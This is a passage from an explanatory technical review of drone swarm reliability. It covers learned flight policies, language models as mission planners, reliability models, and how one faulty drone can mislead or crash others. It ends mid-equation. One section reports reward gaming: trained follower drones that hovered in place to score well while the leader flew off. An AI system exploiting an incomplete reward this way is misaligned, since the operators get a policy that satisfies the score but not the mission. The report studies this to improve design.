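C is the share of people with an adequate connection, F measures how evenly the drones share out data speeds, M is the slowest user's speed, E is energy efficiency and H counts how often users switch between transmitters. C, F, M and E run from 0 to 1. A team reward reflects what the operator wants from the group, but it gives a drone that contributed nothing the same score as the one that closed a gap in coverage. Individual rewards avoid this problem, but may encourage a drone to improve its own score at the group's expense.

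The aim is to maximise the expected sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting less:

J = E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ]

Here E[ ] means the average over many attempts, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is a number below 1. Lai sets γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value. A drone may therefore accept a small loss now to reach a better position later.

Choi and colleagues and Lai both improve the policy with a method called proximal policy optimisation. It compares the result of each action with what the program expected. The difference is the advantage, A. If ρ (rho) is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, the method increases the average of

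min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Choi and colleagues set ε to 0.1. If an action has an advantage of 2 and the new policy makes it 30% more likely, its term in the objective is 1.1 × 2 = 2.2 instead of 1.3 × 2 = 2.6. Clipping discourages large policy changes based on a few lucky attempts.

Lai's system uses central training with decentralised execution. During training, a program called the critic receives the position, velocity and condition of every drone and the position of every user, and estimates the expected score. The policy receives only what one drone can observe. The critic is not needed after training, so each drone can fly with the policy alone.

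The last step is to transfer the policy from simulation to real flight. Choi and colleagues simulated 512 swarms in parallel for a total of 500 million steps. They added position errors, delays of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and neighbours hidden behind one another, all based on measurements of their real equipment. A policy trained with perfect information might depend on details that real sensors cannot supply.

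### What trained swarms have achieved

Choi and colleagues compared their policy with three other ways to follow a leader without radio. All four used the same simulated laser scanner. In each setting, a leader and four followers made 100 attempts. An attempt succeeded if every drone reached the destination without a collision.

| Method | Pillars 5 m apart | Simplified forest | Detailed forest |
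|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 97% | 97% | 72% |
| Following neighbours that fly steadily | 82% | 38% | 31% |
| Flocking rules with obstacle avoidance | 69% | 34% | 22% |
| Reacting to how large neighbours appear | 27% | 6% | 5% |

When there were no obstacles, all four methods succeeded every time, so learning helped only on difficult courses. The policy was trained among pillars, and neither forest was part of its training.

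The team then flew five real drones at two indoor and three outdoor sites without a collision. They report one flight per site, which is little evidence of reliability. If the true success rate were 55%, five successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The real flocks spread out more than the simulated ones. The farthest drone averaged 2.3 to 2.9 metres from the centre, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 metres in simulation.

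Learned policies can also run on very small drones. In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) flew six palm-sized quadcopters, each with 192 kilobytes of memory, at up to 2 metres per second and through gaps only 10 centimetres wider than the drones. In simulations with up to 24 drones, the policy's success rate was 10% higher than that of two conventional planners. During training, when a safety rule detected that a drone was at risk of collision, the program stopped rewarding smooth and economical flight so that the drone would learn to escape first.

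Changed conditions affect some policies much more than others. In *CrazyMARL* (2025), a wind of 3.5 metres per second raised the position error only from 6.4 to 7.7 centimetres in tests with one or two real drones. In *Decentralized Real-Time Planning for Multi-UAV Cooperative Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025), drones carried a load together using policies that imitated a slower planner. The planner always kept the drones at least a metre apart, but the policies had no such fixed limit. The policies worked in simulation, but in real flight the drones gradually drifted towards each other because the position estimates were noisier than in training. The team switched to better measurements of the load's position and trained with random pushes on the load. After that, the drones stayed at least 0.8 metres apart, still less than the planner's limit.

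A learned policy can also perform worse when drones are added. Choi and colleagues tested the policy trained with four followers on a group with ten. Success fell from 97% to 46% among pillars 5 metres apart, but only to 93% without obstacles. The scanners detected little below the horizontal, so the followers had learned to stay at similar heights to keep each other in view. With ten followers, the flock was 4.6 metres across and barely fitted through the gaps.

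Lai simulated the loss of a drone by removing one of the four at random. The other three restored more than 90% of the earlier coverage within 15 time steps. Training had included random failures, and the critic had received the neighbours in shuffled order so that it would not depend on a fixed list. A simpler learning method recovered less well. In the crowded city scenario, data speeds were shared more evenly after the loss, and the fairness score rose from 0.35 to 0.6. Lai attributes this to less interference between the drones, which also means the policy had not been using all four well.

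### Weaknesses of learned policies

A policy can score well and still behave badly if the reward leaves out something the designer wants. Choi and colleagues showed this by removing parts of the reward and training again. Without the flocking terms, the success rate was 0%, because the followers hovered where they started while the leader flew away. Hovering fits the remaining rewards well, since a drone that stays in place rarely hits anything. Without the reward for steady flight, the followers drifted up or down and lost sight of each other, and success fell to 11% even without obstacles.

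Those omissions were deliberate and the results were obvious. An accidental omission may be harder to notice if the tests leave out the same thing. For example, Lai's problem statement requires the drones to stay 10 metres apart, but the reward has no term for the distance between them, and none of the evaluation measures counts collisions.

Policies also depend on the behaviour of the other drones. Drones that train together may learn to rely on competent partners, and then meet one with a damaged sensor. Schilling and colleagues found a related problem when they trained their camera-based policy only on flights by a working flock. The drones collided because those flights included none of the dangerous positions that a working flock avoids. Random flight paths gave the network examples of these positions.

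A larger study suggests that a general noise test will not reveal this weakness. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 3,060 sets of policies and tested each in 27 conditions. The tasks included simulated quadcopter swarms, robot hands, traffic lights and power grids. How well a policy coped with small errors in every agent poorly predicted how well it coped with a larger error in one agent. Designers of drone swarms therefore need a separate test in which one drone in the swarm is badly disturbed.

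Most of these projects also copy one policy to every drone. This speeds up training and makes it easy to add drones, but all the copies make the same mistake in the same situation. If five drones use one policy to inspect a landing site and low sun makes wet ground look solid, all five may approve it. The quorum then fails just as it does when drones copy each other's opinions, even if they have exchanged no messages. Separate sensors and viewing angles help only when they give the policy different enough information.

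Li, Mao and colleagues found that sharing one policy among agents often reduced both performance and robustness. They suggest that a shared policy depends on the other agents behaving as it does, which makes it vulnerable when one of them is disturbed. However, their average result included tasks in which the agents had different jobs. For identical agents, sharing did better in a further analysis, and the team still recommends it. Designers of ordinary drone swarms therefore have good reason to give every drone the same policy, even though this creates a risk of common-cause failure.

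### Language models as planners

With language models, the programs behind chatbots, operators can assign tasks without training a new policy for each mission. An operator describes the mission in ordinary words, and the model turns the description into instructions for the drones. Many designs leave the flying to other software. In *SkySim* (2026), a simulation system, the model may only give a target position for each drone, and a program checks that the answer is a valid list. This check catches badly formed answers but does not show whether the plan is sensible.

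The system in *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) located its target incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions, using three different models. Its developers have not tested it on real drones yet. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) reports tests of six models on four simulated missions. Planning tools made for the task and automatic checks during flight made that system substantially more reliable.

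Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, also tested language models on real drones. Two small drones had to find three numbers in a room, and one of them then had to fly to the chair labelled with their sum. One model, acting as commander, received the images from both drones and wrote an order for each. A separate copy of another model flew each drone. Each commander had six attempts. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in five, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in three and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B in one. In five of the nine failures, the drones did not find and read all the numbers. In three, the system misread the numbers or added them incorrectly, and in one the commander had the correct sum but no drone reached the chair. The team used only two drones because the radio links of a larger group interfered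 with each other.

In simulations with four drones, all nine standard models did better when they commanded separate pilots than when they flew every drone directly. Gemini 3.7 Flash's success rate rose from 50% to 93%. Large models flying the drones directly took about seven seconds to produce four actions at once, so the drones moved only eight times a minute, compared with 29 times under a commander. Some smaller models often sent all four drones the same instruction, as Qwen3.5-27B did in 75% of its movement commands. Separate pilots largely avoided this because each worked from its own drone's images.

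In these swarms, a central commander program receives every drone's images and assigns all the work, so the swarms are not decentralised and depend on that program and its radio links. Delay was also a serious problem in real flight, where Gemini 3.7 Flash lost every moving target it had to follow. Park and colleagues trained a much smaller model that could choose an action in 0.6 seconds. Its average success rate on a single real drone was 55%, the highest of the five models tested, but as a commander in simulation it succeeded in only one of 30 attempts.

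## Does a larger swarm survive more failures?

A large swarm has spare members, so it seems natural that it should survive more failures than a small one. The simplest reliability model agrees. Let N be the number of robots and p the probability that any one of them fails during the mission. If one working robot is enough for the task, the swarm fails only when all N robots fail. Its reliability R, the probability that it completes the task, is then

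R = 1 − pᴺ

With p = 0.1, reliability is 0.9 for one robot, 0.999 for three and 0.99999 for five. Engineers call this a parallel system.

Few swarm tasks fit the formula, because one robot is rarely enough to finish the job. In the field search, five drones each cover one strip. If all five have to work, reliability is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, which is lower than a single drone's 0.9. It rises to 0.92 if any four can finish the search and to 0.99 if any three can. Extra drones therefore improve reliability only if the swarm can still finish the task when some of them fail.

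The failures must also be independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026) rely on independence inside a single drone. Two navigation channels that each fail about once in 10,000 hours should fail together about once in 100 million hours. But if both depend on a power line that fails once in 100,000 hours, the drone loses both channels a thousand times as often.

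Drones in a swarm can also fail together. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) describes a simulated swarm of 30 drones, each with a 1% chance of failing at every time step, whose failures later become correlated. While the failures are independent, five or more drones fail in the same step only about once in 86,000 steps. A shared cause, such as a strong gust, can make such losses far more frequent.

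### Which faults harm the group

These formulas treat a robot as either working or failed. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) examines how different faults affect the rest of the group. It uses failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list every fault they can think of and work out the consequences of each. The paper applies this method to a swarm of wheeled laboratory robots that use radio to stay together, move towards a beacon and surround it.

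They considered six faults and five group behaviours, which gives 30 combinations:

| Fault in one or a few robots | Staying together | Keeping a radio network | Moving to the beacon | Avoiding obstacles | Surrounding the beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | none | none | serious | serious | serious |
| Radio | minor | minor | minor | minor | minor |
| Collision sensors | none | none | none | minor | minor |
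| Beacon sensor | none | none | none | none | none |
| Control system | minor | minor | serious | serious | serious |
| Everything | none | none | none | none | none |

Six combinations are serious, nine are minor and 15 have no effect worth recording. A total breakdown is the worst fault for the individual robot but the least harmful for the group.

To stay together, each robot regularly broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours. If it loses contact with another robot, and no more than two or three of its neighbours are still in touch with that robot, it turns round to avoid leaving the group. A dead robot sends nothing, so the others soon treat it as an obstacle and drive around it. But a robot with failed motors and a working radio still counts as a member, so when the group moves on, the robots nearest to it lose contact and turn back. One or a few such robots can hold the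 whole group in place, although Winfield and Nembrini note that in some simulations the group pulled free.

The table's ratings are judgements, not measurements, and cover faults in less than about 5% of the swarm. The "serious" ratings for the control system are deliberately cautious, since a robot with a crashed program would most likely drive straight ahead and leave the swarm. The figure of 6 out of 30 doesn't mean that a fifth of failures are serious, because some faults may be more common than others. Winfield and Nembrini expect the motor drive to be the least reliable part of the robot, so motor failure may be both serious and common.

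### A model with two kinds of failure

To include this difference, Winfield and Nembrini proposed a multi-state model, in which a robot can be working, partially failed or completely failed. Let p₁ be the probability that a robot's motors fail while the rest of it works, and p₆ the probability that it fails completely. Then

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

The first term is the probability that no robot becomes an anchor. It falls as the swarm grows. The second is the probability that every robot is dead, which shrinks very quickly with each robot added. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, the results are:

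| Robots | No anchor | All dead | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9990 | 0.1 | 0.8990 |
| 2 | 0.9980 | 0.01 | 0.9880 |
| 3 | 0.9970 | 0.001 | 0.9960 |
| 4 | 0.9960 | 0.0001 | 0.9959 |
| 10 | 0.9900 | about 0 | 0.9900 |
| 100 | 0.9048 | about 0 | 0.9048 |

The best size is between three and four robots. Beyond that, each extra robot adds almost no protection against total loss but increases the chance of an anchor.

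Winfield and Nembrini attach "a clear health warning" to this result and concede that it may look meaningless. The formula counts a single surviving robot as a success, though one robot cannot produce the group behaviours they wanted. It also treats any anchor as fatal. They conclude only that useful swarms are larger than the most reliable size, and that designers should work hardest to prevent motor failure. The formula supports the second conclusion, since lowering p₁ to 0.0001 raises the reliability of 100 robots from 0.905 to 0.990.

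They also considered a load-sharing model, in which each failure makes the remaining members more likely to fail, as when an aircraft loses one of its four engines and flies on the other three. They doubted that this model suits a swarm that carries no load, although the surviving drones may have to operate for longer, as happened in the simulated search auction.

### Ten robots and a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield's *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* reports later trials that measured the anchoring effect with ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots that detect each other by flashing infrared light. When a robot has gone 2.5 seconds without having to turn away from a neighbour, it turns towards its estimate of the group's centre.

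Each robot can sense whether another robot is blocking the beacon's light, but not which direction the light comes from. Lit robots keep slightly more distance from their neighbours than shaded ones, and this makes the whole group drift towards the beacon. In the trials, this took at least five robots.

Bjerknes and Winfield therefore began with a k-out-of-N model, in which the swarm works as long as at least k of its N robots do:

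P(k, N, t) = Σᵢ C(N, i) sⁱ(1 − s)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, with s = exp(−t/M)

P is the reliability after time t, and the sum runs over i, the number of working robots, from k to N. C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N, s is the probability that one robot is still working, and M is the mean time between failures. They set M to 8 hours, a figure from a two-year record of 13 robots of other types, but suspected that their own robots failed more often.

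With k = 5 and N = 10, reliability is 0.995 after 100 minutes, 0.92 after 200 and 0.71 after 300. The swarm covered only 12.4 centimetres a minute, so it would travel about 12 metres in the first 100 minutes.

This calculation counts the working robots but ignores what the failed ones do to them. To measure that, Bjerknes and Winfield made robots fail on purpose and timed what they call self-repair. This is the time from the failure until the last robot of the remaining group has escaped the failed one's influence. They ran each case ten times:

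| Failure | Mean self-repair time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 s | 174 s |
| One complete | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two complete | 453 s | 172 s |
| One partial (motors only) | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two partial | 1,279 s | not given, as only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

One dead robot delayed the group by 59 seconds on average. With ten runs and this much variation, that could easily be chance. A robot whose motors had failed but which kept signalling delayed the group by 551 seconds, which is too much to attribute to chance.

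A swarm can break down even when it has enough working robots. In the ten runs with two partial failures, eight healthy robots remained, well above the minimum of five, but the swarm broke down in four of the runs. Even in the six successful runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

In *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems* (2016), Timmis, Ismail and colleagues repeated the set-up in simulation. Bjerknes and Winfield belonged to this team, so the study is not an independent check. Ten simulated robots reached the beacon after about 600 seconds without failures, 700 with one immobile robot and 850 with two. With three, the swarm stopped around the failed robots and never reached the beacon. The simulated swarm tolerated more failures than the laboratory one, for which two partial failures could already be too many.

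The team also ran four real e-pucks until their wheels stopped. The robots' lights kept signalling for another 26 to 30 minutes. A robot with a low battery can therefore act as an anchor for about half an hour before it becomes a harmless obstacle.

### Why repair takes longer in a larger swarm

Bjerknes and Winfield wanted to know whether more robots would make this swarm more reliable. Two properties of the swarm work against that. Its speed v falls as it grows, and its diameter d increases:

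v = C/√N

d = D√N

C and D are constants for a given swarm. The diameter grows with the square root of N because the robots spread over an area. Since a robot can fail anywhere in the group, the others have to move half a diameter on average to leave it behind. The self-repair time is therefore

t = (d/2)/v = (D/2C)N = SN

A swarm twice the size has to travel about 1.4 times as far at about 70% of the speed, so it takes twice as long. Ten robots with one partial failure took a measured 879 seconds, which gives S = 87.9 seconds per robot.

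Forty robots then need 40 × 87.9 = 3,516 seconds, nearly an hour. With a mean time between failures of 8 hours, or 28,800 seconds, the probability that a given robot fails in that time is 1 − exp(−3,516/28,800) = 0.115, so 4.6 of the 40 are expected to fail. Bjerknes and Winfield assume that the swarm tolerates 10% of its members failing, because ten robots always recovered from one partial failure but not from two. Forty robots can therefore lose four, and the probability of losing no more than that is about 0.5.

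The same calculation for other sizes shows how quickly reliability falls:

| Robots | Self-repair time | Expected failures in that time | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 879 s | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 1,758 s | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 3,516 s | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 80 | 7,032 s | 17.3 | 8 | 0.005 |

When a swarm doubles in size, the number of failures it can tolerate also doubles, but the expected number of failures nearly quadruples because twice as many robots are exposed for twice as long. The two numbers are equal at about 35 robots, and a much larger swarm would be stuck almost from the start. If the robots run for 24 hours between failures instead of 8, the swarm size at which reliability is 0.9 rises from about 20 robots to 70.

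The exact limit is much less certain than the trend. Bjerknes and Winfield did not test a swarm of forty robots, and they admit that the 10% tolerance may not hold for larger swarms. The value of S comes from ten runs whose times varied widely. Bjerknes and Winfield also treat every failure as the worst kind, although the 8-hour figure covers all faults. If only one failure in three left a robot immobile but signalling, such robots would appear at the same rate as in the 24-hour case, and a swarm of forty would have a reliability of about 0.98, ignoring the slight delay from dead robots.

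### Does a failed drone hold the others back?

Motor failure usually has a different result in the air. Giacomossi and colleagues calculate that a motor fault can take just 80 to 150 milliseconds to tilt a 10-kilogram, six-rotor drone too far to recover. If the flight controller does not react in time, the drone falls out of the group. For the drones still flying, this is close to a complete failure, which the ground robots tolerated well.

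Other faults leave a drone in the air. A drone with a weak battery may fly slowly, and one whose failsafe makes it hold position keeps broadcasting. *Bugs with Features* (2025) reports tests with 40 robots that coordinate by sight, a fifth of them slowed to 30% of normal speed. The group aligned its directions sooner and more closely when the healthy robots detected and avoided the slow ones. In a swarm that coordinates by sight, even a robot that has failed completely may influence the others, because they can still see it.

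Whether a hovering drone can hold back a flock depends on the flocking rule. Under the velocity formula of Schilling and colleagues, with the same weights as before (10, 0.1 and 1), a drone whose only neighbour stops and hovers continues towards the goal. It stops 16 metres past that neighbour, where cohesion balances the pull of the goal. If nine healthy drones fly with one that hovers, each averages over nine neighbours, so the failed drone has only a ninth of the influence. The centre of the group then gets about 90 metres from the failed drone before it stops.

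The nine would lose contact with the failed drone and fly on if their radio range were 50 metres, the shortest in the Budapest flock, but at 100 metres, the longest, the failed drone could hold them back. A larger group reduces the influence of one failed member. A stronger pull towards the goal also helps, and drones can have one because, unlike the e-pucks, they usually know where the goal is. Drones can therefore often leave a failed drone behind, but the designer has to check this for the rule and radio in use.

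The figure of 8 hours between failures also comes from ground robots, and drones fly for much shorter periods. If it applied to drones, about a third of 20-minute flights with ten drones would include at least one failure, and so would about four in five flights with forty. Operators of large swarms should therefore expect to fly with faulty members routinely.

*Exploration and Coverage with Swarms of Settling Agents* (2022) describes drones that land at chosen points to form a network while others fly overhead. If a flying drone fails, the swarm takes longer to cover the area, and the falling drone may destroy a landed one below it.

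Redundancy in a swarm does not protect people on the ground. Giacomossi and colleagues class the uncontrolled crash of a single drone as hazardous in its own right and aim for less than one in 10 million flight hours. If each of 100 drones just meets that target, the swarm has a crash about once in every 100,000 hours of flight. So as a swarm grows, it may become more likely to finish its search, but a crash also becomes more likely.

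### When greater numbers help

Bjerknes and Winfield limit their conclusion to what they call team work, in which the result depends on robots interacting. It does not cover parallel work, in which any robot could do the job alone and more robots only make it faster. Bjerknes and Winfield argue that one counterexample is enough to refute the general belief that swarms are robust and can grow without difficulty. They are right, but one counterexample does not show how many swarms share the problem.

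In *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe (2025) simulated both kinds of work with 5, 10 and 20 ground robots that carried items back to a base. In some runs, between 20% and 60% of the robots had motors that gradually wore out. In an open arena where every robot knew its position, the faulty robots hardly affected the healthy ones. In groups of ten, each healthy robot collected a median of 10 items in 15 minutes when no robots were faulty and 9 to 11 when some were.

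The results were different when the robots had to pass through corridors and could find their position only through a chain of other robots leading to the base. In a swarm of ten, the median number of items fell from 4 to 0 or 1. In a swarm of twenty, it stayed at 4 or 5. The larger swarm survived better here, presumably because it had robots to spare for the chain. But when 60% of the twenty had failing sensors instead of failing motors, the median fell to 2.

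O'Keeffe also found that dead robots can obstruct working ones. In one set of tests, faulty robots shut down where they stood and new ones replaced them. The abandoned robots blocked corridors, sometimes completely. In open spaces they tended to form clusters, because a robot that has to steer around a dead one spends longer near it and is more likely to break down there. The cluster then becomes harder to get around.

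A swarm can withstand very heavy losses if crashed robots do not block the others. Amir and Bruckstein (2019), in *Fast Uniform Dispersion of a Crash-prone Swarm*, proved this for robots that enter an unknown area one after another until one has settled at every location. The upper limit on the time needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − c), where c measures how often robots crash on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with c = 0, the limit is twice as long at c = 0.5 and five times as long at c = 0.8. In one simulation with 62 locations, 56% of the robots that entered crashed, but the rest still filled every location.

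Amir and Bruckstein's proof assumes that every crashed robot disappears, so none is left to mislead or hold back the others. They give falling aircraft as an example. The proof also assumes that the supply of replacements is unlimited and that robots never fail once they have settled.

In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, Horaira (2026) tested a limited supply of drones in a two-dimensional simulation. The 34 drones formed a picture, and then some vanished without warning. Each drone regularly renews a claim to its place, and unrenewed claims fade like the digital pheromone marks described earlier. The places are ranked by importance, so the survivors can move from minor places to major ones and redraw the picture with fewer points.

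After half the drones vanished, the survivors restored the picture in 96% to 100% of runs, depending on the version of the method. After three quarters vanished, they did so in 71% to 96% of runs. A swarm can survive such losses when its task shrinks with the number of drones instead of requiring a fixed minimum number.

Size still had a drawback in Horaira's simulations. Drones overlapped in only 5 of 21,088 runs with the main method, but four of those five were traffic jams in swarms of 150 or 300 drones. With the same method, the survivors needed a median of 186 time steps to recover from losing half the swarm, compared with 27 for a central planner with perfect knowledge. They spent about 79 of those steps waiting for old claims to fade. Faster fading would shorten the recovery, but drones would then mistake a neighbour with a poor radio link for a dead one.

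In these simulations, every lost drone failed completely, and the others detected the loss when it stopped transmitting. A drone with a broken lamp but a working radio would keep its place in a light display, like the drone with the dead camera in the field search. Engineers can specify partial faults separately to make sure they are tested. Under the example requirements in *AERoS* (2023), a safety method for robot swarms, high-impact collisions must rise by less than 0.1% over a day when half the robots have lost half their wheel motors. The same limit applies when a tenth of the robots cannot communicate at all.

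*Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) reports that motors often stopped temporarily during outdoor trials on water, leaving robots stationary or moving in circles. This did not compromise the swarm's overall performance. However, most of these motors started again, and nobody systematically introduced faults to find the point at which the swarm would break down.

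All these comparisons assume that additional robots are as good as the first ones, but with a fixed budget, a larger swarm means cheaper robots. Soma, Talamali and colleagues (2026), in *Split over n resource sharing problem*, simulated robots that divide a fixed total size among themselves to cover an area. They assumed that a single large robot never fails and that smaller robots fail more often as their number grows. When the failure rate rose slowly with the number of robots, a swarm of 1,000 covered the area faster than the single robot, while small groups eventually fell behind it. When the rate rose quickly, the single robot overtook groups of every size. Assuming that the single robot never fails favours it, but the simulation shows that a buyer needs to know how much reliability each drone loses as its price falls.

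## How does one drone's fault spread to the others?

In the experiments with ground robots, a robot with dead motors held back healthy ones because it kept signalling and they kept steering by it. Flying drones depend on each other in more ways. A drone that broadcasts a false heading or position puts that error into its neighbours' calculations. A drone that swerves can cause a larger swerve in the drone behind it. If a drone that relays messages fails, its traffic moves to other drones, which may lack the capacity to carry it.

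### One drone stuck at 90 degrees

In the earlier consensus example, three drones in a line started with headings of 0, 30 and 90 degrees and agreed on 40. Now suppose that a software fault freezes drone 3's heading at 90. Drone 3 still broadcasts, but no longer adjusts to drone 2. The two healthy drones follow the same rule as before and correct a third of the difference from each neighbour:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + ⅓(x₂(t) − x₁(t))

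x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + ⅓(x₁(t) − x₂(t)) + ⅓(90 − x₂(t))

| Update | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 (stuck) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| 2 | 20 | 46.7 | 90 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 52.2 | 90 |
| 10 | 66.4 | 75.4 | 90 |
| 20 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 90 |
| 30 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 90 |

The headings stop changing only when both corrections are zero. Drone 1's correction is zero only if x₁ equals x₂. That leaves only the second correction in drone 2's formula, which is zero only if x₂ is 90. Both healthy drones therefore end at 90, whatever their starting headings. The total of the headings no longer stays at 120 but rises until all three are 90, because drone 3 pulls drone 2's heading towards its own without changing its own heading.

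Making the swarm larger slows this process but doesn't prevent it. In any connected group that relies on this rule alone, one frozen member eventually draws all the others to its value. If two members freeze at different values, the group never agrees. For example, with drone 1 stuck at 0 and drone 3 at 90, drone 2 settles at 45.

The fault is also hard to see from the result, because the three drones end in perfect agreement. A monitor that measures only disagreement would detect no problem. The leader in a leader-follower group broadcasts its heading and ignores everyone else's, exactly as drone 3 does here. The other drones need more information to tell a leader from a faulty drone.

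### Faults that come and go

An intermittent fault is harder for an engineer to find than a permanently frozen heading, because it appears, disappears and may return. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, name radio interference, failing sensors and software bugs as possible causes. Their main example is a satellite signal that sometimes weakens among obstacles, so that a drone's estimate of its position is wrong for a while and then right again.

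Even a single wrong message can have a lasting effect. Suppose the three drones are healthy and all fly at 40 degrees, but interference corrupts one message, so drone 2 receives 100 from drone 3 instead of 40. Drone 2 corrects a third of the apparent difference and turns 20 degrees, to 60. The next message is correct, and normal averaging continues from 40, 60 and 40. The group settles at 46.7 degrees, 6.7 degrees off its original heading. Ten such errors in the same direction would turn it by 67 degrees. Consensus alone would not bring the group back to 40, but a swarm that also steers towards a shared goal would recover.

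Drone 3's fault is intermittent, so the drone works normally by the time anyone checks it. Many existing methods use a time-out, which treats a robot as dead if it does not answer within a set time. A drone with an intermittent fault does answer, so the time-out is never triggered. Other methods watch a robot's behaviour for longer, but Oğuz and colleagues expect them to react too slowly to catch a fault that lasts only moments. They add that such faults are much easier to detect in a network with fixed links. In a swarm, the links change as the drones move, so there is no stable pattern to compare a suspicious message with. They knew of no earlier method for detecting intermittent faults in robot swarms.

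### A healthy drone hits the obstacle

A wrong position can do more immediate damage than a wrong heading. Yao and colleagues simulated swarms flying past an obstacle to a destination, and gave one drone in each swarm a false position. They looked for missions in which that drone was unharmed but a healthy one crashed.

In one five-drone example, drone 5 is about to pass an obstacle safely when drone 4, which has false position data, drifts away and widens the gap between them. The formation rule pulls drone 5 after drone 4, and this pull is stronger than the push away from the obstacle. Drone 5 flies into the obstacle although its own sensors and motors work, so an investigator who examined only its wreck would find no fault.

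Suppose, for example, that an obstacle pushes a drone sideways at up to 2 metres per second, while the formation rule pulls it the other way at 0.1 metres per second for each metre between it and its neighbour. With a gap of 15 metres, the pull is 1.5 metres per second and the drone clears the obstacle. If a 10-metre position error widens the gap to 25 metres, the pull rises to 2.5 metres per second and the drone steers towards the obstacle.

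Yao and colleagues tested two control algorithms. One was a version of the Vicsek model with added terms for spacing, obstacles and the destination, and the other was Olfati-Saber's flocking method. Two programs searched for collisions by rerunning missions with different faulty drones and different errors. SwarmFuzzGraph tries the drones with the most influence on others first. SwarmFuzzBinary looks for pairs in which a large error in one drone makes the other pass the obstacle on the opposite side, because some smaller error should then send it straight into the obstacle. The table gives the share of missions in which each program found at least one such collision:

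| Algorithm and search program | Position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek, SwarmFuzzGraph | 5 m | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| Vicsek, SwarmFuzzGraph | 10 m | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| Vicsek, SwarmFuzzBinary | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek, SwarmFuzzBinary | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber, SwarmFuzzBinary | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber, SwarmFuzzBinary | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

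For the Vicsek algorithm, SwarmFuzzGraph averaged 48.8% and SwarmFuzzBinary averaged 60.2%. For Olfati-Saber's algorithm, SwarmFuzzBinary averaged 86.5%, while SwarmFuzzGraph found nothing because its method of measuring influence did not suit the way those drones were connected. SwarmFuzzGraph's result therefore did not mean that the swarm was safe.

The rates rise with swarm size in every row. Yao and colleagues explain that larger swarms are denser, which leaves each drone less room to avoid a collision. The number of possible collisions also grows. With one obstacle, five drones have 5 possible collisions with the obstacle and 10 with each other, while fifteen drones have 15 and 105.

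In Olfati-Saber's algorithm, obstacle avoidance takes priority over formation. This prevented collisions with the obstacle, but healthy drones hit each other instead. In one case, the formation rule pulled a healthy drone towards the obstacle. It stopped there, hemmed in by its neighbours, and another healthy drone ran into it. In another, one drone swerved around the obstacle into the path of a second. The errors that caused such collisions lasted only 1.15 seconds on average, compared with 8 seconds for the Vicsek algorithm, so a brief intermittent fault could be enough to cause one.

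These rates come from programs that searched for the worst error in each mission, so they are not crash probabilities. A random search succeeded only about a seventh as often as SwarmFuzzBinary. Yao and colleagues used only simulation, with one arrangement of obstacles, a constant error and no wind. They tested only these two algorithms but expect others to have the same weakness, since all must balance formation against avoidance.

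### Movement that grows along a line

Problems can also spread when drones have correct information, if each one overreacts to the one ahead. The NASA report *String Stability of a Linear Formation Flight Control System* (Allen, Ryan and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of pilots flying in a line through cloud. Each pilot sees only the aircraft ahead, copies its movements and slightly overshoots, so a small sway becomes a large one by the end of the line.

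Engineers call a line string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one aircraft to the next. They measure this with the gain, which is the size of a follower's movement divided by the size of the movement ahead of it. The gain depends on how fast the leading aircraft sways, so the condition has to hold at every frequency ω (omega):

|G(ω)| ≤ 1

The gains multiply, so if all n followers have the same gain G, the last one moves |G|ⁿ times as far as the leader. With a gain of 1.1, a sway of one metre becomes 1.1²⁰ = 6.7 metres at the twentieth follower. With a gain of 0.9, it shrinks to 0.9²⁰ = 0.12 metres. A test with two drones would hardly distinguish the two designs, because the first follower moves 1.1 metres in one case and 0.9 in the other.

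An aircraft can be perfectly stable by itself and still form an unstable line. Allen and colleagues compare two simple autopilots:

G₁(s) = 100/(s² + 6s + 100) and G₂(s) = 100/(s² + 16s + 100)

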